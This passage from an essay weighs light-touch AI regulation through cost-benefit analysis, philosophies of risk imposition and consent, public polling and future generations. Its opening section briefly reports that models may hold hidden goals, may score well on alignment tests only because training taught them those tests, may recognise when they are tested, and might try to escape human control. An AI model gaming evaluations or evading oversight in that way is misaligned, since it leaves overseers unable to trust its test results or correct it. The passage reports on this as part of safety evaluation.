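The best available evidence about current models comes from their developers and a few outside reviewers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses its conclusions in words, such as "very unlikely" for the possibility that its models have severe hidden goals that affect their behaviour everywhere. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

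A cost-benefit analysis needs a more precise probability than "low". That could mean 1 in 1,000 a year or 1 in a million, and the $30 billion rule could be worth having in the first case but not in the second.

Three researchers at METR, one of the organisations that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion, assessed Anthropic's argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

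For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it asked for no redactions. The company gave METR much more information for a second review, which covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

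Better access alone won't produce a number for the risk. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

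Evaluators can be more confident that a model is safe when they can show it is unable to do something dangerous, because then they don't need to know what it would try to do. For the July models, this inability is good evidence against expensive emergency restrictions. That evidence weakens with each more capable model. Once a model could cause a catastrophe, the case for its safety depends on the evidence about alignment and safeguards that METR found inadequate. A government could therefore keep duties light as long as outside testers can rule out dangerous abilities, and require stronger proof of safety when they no longer can.

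## Who gains, who bears the risk, and whether the total is enough

Every calculation so far has added up gains and losses regardless of whose they are. Someone could accept all the numbers and still object that a larger total doesn't justify putting some people in danger for the benefit of others. This objection challenges the fourth premise of the argument for light-touch regulation, that only the total matters.

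Suppose a product gives 10 million users a benefit worth 50 dollars each and causes 20 deaths. The benefits total 500 million dollars. If each life is valued at 10 million dollars, the deaths cost 200 million, so the product passes a net-benefit test by 300 million. The result is the same whether the users share the risk equally or it all falls on 1,000 people who don't use the product.

| | Users share the risk | 1,000 bystanders bear it |
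|---|---|---|
| Each exposed person's risk of death | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Cost of that risk to the person | $20 | $200,000 |
| Benefit to the same person | $50 | Nothing |
| Net benefit to everyone together | $300 million | $300 million |

When users share the risk, each has a net gain of 30 dollars and good reason to want the product sold. When bystanders bear the risk instead, they face a 2 per cent chance of death so that users they don't know can each gain 50 dollars.

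Part of the problem is that regulators estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, such as the extra pay people accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Someone who would take 20 dollars for a 1-in-500,000 risk might refuse 200,000 dollars for a 1-in-50 risk. The product fails the test if each bystander would demand more than 500,000 dollars, because the harm then exceeds the benefit. If they would settle for less, the total is positive but the moral objection remains.

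### Compensation in theory and in practice

Economists usually use the Kaldor-Hicks test to defend adding up gains and losses. Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed versions of it in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* stresses that the payments need only be possible. A reform that actually leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off is a Pareto improvement, and everyone would have reason to support it.

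In the example, charging each user 20 dollars would raise enough to pay each bystander 200,000 dollars. If the bystanders would accept that sum, everyone could agree to the product. But the product passes the test even without the charge, when the users keep all their gains and the bystanders get nothing. According to *CBA Generalized*, economists have been split over this since Kaldor's paper. One camp accepts the test and the cost-benefit analysis built on it, while the other accepts only Pareto improvements unless the analyst states openly how much each person's welfare counts.

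The test can also favour whichever law is already in force. Suppose each bystander would demand 600,000 dollars to accept the risk. If the product is not yet on sale, its users can't afford to compensate the bystanders, so under the test it should stay off the market. If it is already on sale, each bystander would have to pay 500,000 dollars to get the users to give it up. Most people don't have that much, so the product should stay on the market. *Non-monetary Valuation* (Lozada, 2022) shows that the test can even rank policies in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

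Under light-touch regulation, the courts are supposed to turn possible compensation into actual payment. This fails when a company can't pay, and it also fails when nobody can identify the victims. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals, each of which gives cancer to five of the 1,000 people exposed to it:

- One causes a cancer so rare that every patient must be a victim.
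- Another raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, so nobody can tell which five patients it harmed.
- The last raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, and researchers can't distinguish the increase from chance.

A court could order full compensation for the victims of the rare cancer. It could perhaps award each leukaemia patient a third of full damages. The lung cancer victims would get nothing, because nobody could show that the chemical had harmed any of them.

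### Giving more weight to poorer people

Adding up dollars also treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Econlib's *When Is a Change a Good Thing?* objects that nothing entitles us to assume that one person's 100-dollar gain exactly offsets another's 100-dollar loss. The usual correction is to multiply each person's gains and losses by a distributional weight:

**Weight = (average income ÷ the person's income)^e**

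The number e measures the same thing as risk aversion in Jones's models. If e is 1, a dollar counts twice as much for someone who earns half the average, and half as much for someone who earns twice the average.

If all the users in the example earned twice the average, the cost of the deaths in the table would still be 200 million dollars, because American regulators assign the same dollar value to a life whatever the person's income.

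| e | Weighted benefits | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | $500 million | $300 million |
| 1 | $250 million | $50 million |
| 1.3 | $203 million | $3 million |
| 1.4 | $189 million | −$11 million |

Britain's Treasury has used a value of 1.3. The American budget office recommended 1.4 in 2023, in guidance that the Trump administration withdrew in 2025. The product in this example narrowly passes at 1.3 and narrowly fails at 1.4.

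Weighting can also strengthen the case for light rules. If the users earned half the average and e was 1, the benefits would count as 1 billion dollars and the product would pass by 800 million. A cheap tool that gave legal or medical advice to people who couldn't otherwise afford it would look much better with weights.

But these weights depend on income, not on who bears the risk. If everyone in the example earned the average, weighting would change nothing, and the product would pass by 300 million dollars whether users or bystanders were in danger. Prioritarianism is a broader view that gives extra weight to people who are badly off in any way. KTH's *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* (2018) describes a paper in which Per Wikman-Svahn and Lars Lindblom argue that a version of prioritarianism can meet many of the ethical demands on risk management if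 it also considers people's responsibility for their own situation. But a prioritarian who ignores responsibility and looks only at how people's lives turn out might see little difference between endangering users and endangering bystanders, because 20 people die either way.

### Putting other people at risk

Many philosophers judge a risk by how it came to fall on someone. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself counts as a violation. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive a car. If only a probability above some limit counts, somebody has to justify the limit. Nozick doubted that a theory of rights could do so, because such theories set no minimum size for harms that are certain, so even stealing a penny violates the owner's rights.

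Nozick considered letting people take risks with others as long as they pay full compensation, which leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. He worried that people would still fear some harms even if they were sure to be compensated, so society may prohibit some risky activities. But he thought that a prohibition can create victims too. If society forbids a person with epilepsy to drive, it should help with the cost of getting around. By the same reasoning, people who got a useful product banned might owe something to anyone the ban seriously disadvantaged, though losing a 50-dollar benefit would hardly count as a serious disadvantage.

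Zimmerman (2006), in *Risk, Rights, and Restitution*, discusses Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a woman who turns on her stove and, by a freak accident, causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that it was permissible for the woman to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. If so, a company could be right to sell a product that occasionally kills someone and still owe the victim's family compensation. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, likewise holds that only some risks require the consent of the person exposed to them, and that someone who imposes a risk must, at least in some cases, compensate a person it harms.

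Thomson also raised the opposite puzzle, a grave risk that harms nobody. Suppose a man plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger and the chamber is empty. Smith notes in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that bystanders could have used force to stop him and a court could punish him, even though the stranger was unhurt. A natural explanation is that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but this brings back Nozick's question about how much risk the right allows.

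### A fair share of the benefits

Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, accepts that people have such a right and asks what can override it. He argues that a larger total isn't always enough. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop the leak but would have a 90 per cent chance of dying. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 if the repairman is sent and 10 if the gas is released, so anyone who wanted to minimise deaths would send him. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to, because sending him would be unfair and infringe his rights.

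Allowing a risk only when it benefits the person exposed to it would be too strict. A pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's car and could veto it, and everyone could veto everyone else in the same way. Hansson therefore considers the whole system of risks and benefits. Pedestrians accept the danger from other people's cars and, in exchange, may drive too. The exchange can also be indirect, as when one person lives near a factory that makes goods for others, who live near factories that make goods for that person.

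A system could benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson describes a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule is that nobody should face a risk unless it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

The 1,000 bystanders could be part of such a system if they gained enough from other products. But each bears a risk worth 200,000 dollars, so a bystander who gained 30 dollars from each product they used would need more than 6,600 products to break even. Hansson's rule is much easier to satisfy when risks are small and fall on different people each time. Hansson acknowledges that the rule also leaves open how to decide whether a system is equitable.

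Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests starting by sorting people into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. One person can have several roles. In the example, the users benefit and may also be exposed, the bystanders are only exposed, and the company decides and profits.

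### Prospects and outcomes

Contractualist philosophers ask whether we can justify an action to each person affected. They compare individual complaints instead of adding them up, so no number of mild headaches can outweigh one death. This is straightforward when everyone knows what will happen, but when there is risk, they disagree about whether to judge people's prospects beforehand or their outcomes afterwards.

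Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging by prospects. His main example, as Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets it out, concerns a virus that will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full recovery and a 0.1 per cent chance of death.
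- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but can't help 1,000 others, whose names we know.

Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Each child's prospects are then worth 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2, so anyone who cared only about a particular child would choose Vaccine 2. Vaccine 3 is worth nothing to the 1,000 known children. Frick therefore ranks Vaccine 2 first and Vaccine 3 last, although we would expect 1,000 children to die with either. Someone who judges by outcomes would choose Vaccine 1, because at least one child almost certainly dies with either of the others.

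Applied to the 20 deaths, the different approaches give these results:

| Way of judging | Users share the risk | 1,000 bystanders bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Total net benefit | Allow | Allow |
| Hansson's rule | Allow, if users get a fair share of the benefits | Forbid, unless the wider system makes up for the risk |
| Prospects (Frick) | Allow | Forbid |
| Outcomes | Forbid | Forbid |

Frick's approach matches what most people would probably say about both cases, but it depends heavily on what people know. Rüger imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. We must let the villain either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving those hostages disfigured with lives worth 9.5 out of 10. If we know that Zeta is in the weak box, we should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, we should let him kill, because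 each hostage's prospects are worth 9.62 if he kills one person and 9.52 if he disfigures 25. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

Similarly, suppose the 1,000 people a product endangers are Americans with a rare gene, but nobody knows who has it. Each American then faces a 1-in-17-million risk, worth about 59 cents. If everyone is equally likely to be a user, the expected benefit is $1.47 per person, so the product improves everyone's prospects until a study finds the gene. A company could therefore make its product look acceptable by not investigating. Frick partly blocks this, because he accepts ignorance as a justification only when finding out would cost more than we could reasonably expect anyone to spend.

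Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, objects that judging by prospects can be callous. In his example, Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris from a passing aeroplane. Ten million people like Jeb each face a one-in-a-million risk of such an injury, and full compensation would be 500,000 dollars. The airlines could pay each injured person that sum, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance and the injured nothing more. Both plans cost about 5 million dollars and are worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so a contractualist who looks only at prospects has no reason to prefer either. Endörfer thinks 50 cents is plainly not enough for Jeb's arm.

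One reply is that people dislike risk and would prefer the insurance-like payment. Endörfer answers that a slightly larger payment in advance would change their preference, but Jeb would still end up with far too little. Endörfer instead judges by outcomes but allows a risky activity if the victims receive enough compensation. This would permit air travel, which judging by outcomes alone seems to forbid. The product that kills 20 people would still be forbidden, because no payment can compensate someone for their own death.

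### Replies from defenders of the total

In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried (2015) argues that both kinds of contractualism fail as general rules. Judging by outcomes would forbid even building a bridge, because almost any useful activity will eventually kill somebody, and that person would have rejected it if they had known. If people judge by their prospects, each will choose the rules that give them the best expected result. These are roughly the rules that maximise the total, so contractualists who judge by prospects would reach much the same answer as cost-benefit analysis.

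Fried's argument works well when users share the risk. But it assumes that gains and risks are evenly spread beforehand, and Fried acknowledges that the two approaches can diverge when they are not. She regards uneven risks of physical harm as exceptions, because we usually can't tell in advance who is in more danger than average. The 1,000 bystanders are such an exception.

Another reply is that people who are denied a benefit also lose something. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, a 50-dollar benefit is worth as much as removing a 1-in-200,000 risk of death. Suppose the product removes that risk instead of saving its users money. It would then save 50 of the 10 million users while killing 20 bystanders. Frick's approach would still seem to forbid the product, even though 30 more people would die without it, because a bystander facing a 2 per cent risk has a much stronger complaint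 than a user facing a 1-in-200,000 risk.

This is the hardest case for anyone who ignores the total. Opponents can answer that killing 20 people is worse than failing to save 50, and many people think causing a death is morally different from not preventing one. They would still have to explain how large the difference is. If the product saved 50,000 users, very few people would ban it to protect 20 bystanders.

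Defenders of judging by total net benefit can also argue that we should judge a general policy instead of each product separately. Hicks argued in 1941 that if a society approves every change that passes his test, the losers from one change will probably gain from others, and almost everyone should be better off in the long run. Suppose the United States approved 1,000 products like the one in the example, with different users and victims each time. The average American would gain about $1,470 in benefits and face a total 1 in 17,000 risk of death, valued at about $590.

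But this holds only if the risks fall on different people each time. If the same 1,000 bystanders faced a 2 per cent risk of death from every product, about half would be dead after 35 products. Hicks's argument therefore supports using the total as a general guide and checking whether the same people keep losing.

A regulator can combine a limit on individual risk with a net-benefit test. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public, and weighs costs and benefits below that level. If the bystanders' risk all fell in one year, it would be 200 times the limit. Nozick could call the limit arbitrary, but speed limits are open to the same objection. The greater difficulty is that a limit works only when someone can estimate each person's risk.

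### Consent and superintelligence

Companies could also ask people for permission to expose them to risk, but Hansson thinks requiring actual consent would lead to stalemate, with each person blocking everyone else's cars and coal fires. Asking what people would agree to in ideal conditions doesn't settle much either, because reasonable people differ over how to decide under risk.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* applied a version of this idea to AI in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in" (full text in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, organised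 the statement. The signatories come from across politics, science and public life (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025), and the statement's website has counted more than 71,000 signatures.

Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that "nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK". Another signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. But the proposal also requires public support, so the prohibition would remain if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe but most people still didn't want it.

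*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports an argument over how such a prohibition would work. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected that nobody had explained this. He thought enforcement would require a dangerously powerful global body, and that research could hardly continue if developers had to prove safety first. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people could rightly call for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, expects it to have little effect on ordinary AI, because it covers only systems that might plausibly become superintelligent. One of his readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions.

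Public support is also different from individual consent. In a vote on the product in the example, 10 million users would outvote 1,000 bystanders. Requiring majority support protects the public from a few developers, which makes sense for a danger that threatens everyone, but it doesn't protect a small group that the majority is willing to put at risk. A vote in one country also leaves out everyone abroad.

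### What surveys can and cannot show

Opinion surveys come closest to measuring public consent. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and only 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was too quick, as did 54 per cent of Republicans. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, using a panel chosen to represent the whole population, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

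About eight in ten of the same people also said that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important priority for the government, and about as many said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. They also had little faith in those who would write the rules. In Labow's figures, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one.

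These answers are strong evidence that most Americans are uneasy about the pace of AI. They are much weaker evidence of support for any particular rule, because someone can say AI is developing too fast and still oppose a rule that would delay a useful medical tool by a year. Researchers could test which trade-offs people would accept by asking them to choose between, for example, getting a product now with 20 expected deaths and getting it six months later with two.

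Outside the United States, Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (*Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, 2025) report from a survey in six countries that citizens don't favour deregulation or unchecked AI innovation. They also complain that policymakers leave citizens out of the debate, noting that the European Commission's plan for AI mentions innovation 62 times in 25 pages and citizens only six times. The survey is evidence against any government's claim that the public supports deregulation. It is weaker evidence against light-touch regulation itself, because existing law still applies to AI under it, so innovation is not unchecked.

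Campaigners can easily read too much into a poll. In the Future of Life Institute's own survey, 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95 per cent could include people who were unsure or who wanted modest rules and fast progress.

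We can also learn almost nothing about small groups from a national survey. If 1,000 Americans faced a serious risk, a random sample of 2,140 adults would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including even one of them. To find out whether they accept the risk, somebody would have to identify them and ask.

### People who are not yet born

Nobody can ask future people for their consent or pay them compensation, although decisions about AI could affect them more than anyone alive. How much they count depends first on discounting. At a rate of 5 per cent a year, one death today counts as much as about 130 deaths a century from now. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and future generations will probably be richer, but those reasons don't show that a later death matters less. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible"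 to discount later enjoyments merely because they are later.

Most of the people affected by extinction would be those who, as a result, are never born. Druzin and colleagues cite Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both human extinction and the permanent destruction of humanity's potential. That definition suits people who think it would be a great loss if future generations never existed. But Druzin and colleagues derive the duty they place on governments from the right to life, which most naturally protects people who exist.

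Counting future people equally with those alive now makes reducing the risk of extinction much more valuable. If 100 million people were born every year for another 10,000 years, there would be a trillion future people. A rule that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would, on average, save 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive now and allow a million others to be born who otherwise would not be. A one-year delay in AI's benefits would matter little over 10,000 years, so counting future people favours stricter rules if those rules reduce the danger. It favours lighter rules if stricter ones would increase the danger, for example by delaying a defence against a pandemic.

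Opponents of light-touch regulation therefore can't easily combine their two strongest arguments. The objection on behalf of the 1,000 bystanders depends on each bystander having a complaint that a larger total can't cancel. But a person who never exists has no complaint, so the trillion future people matter only if we add up lives. Anyone who counts them accepts that totals matter, and has to explain why the users' 500 million dollars shouldn't count in the same way.
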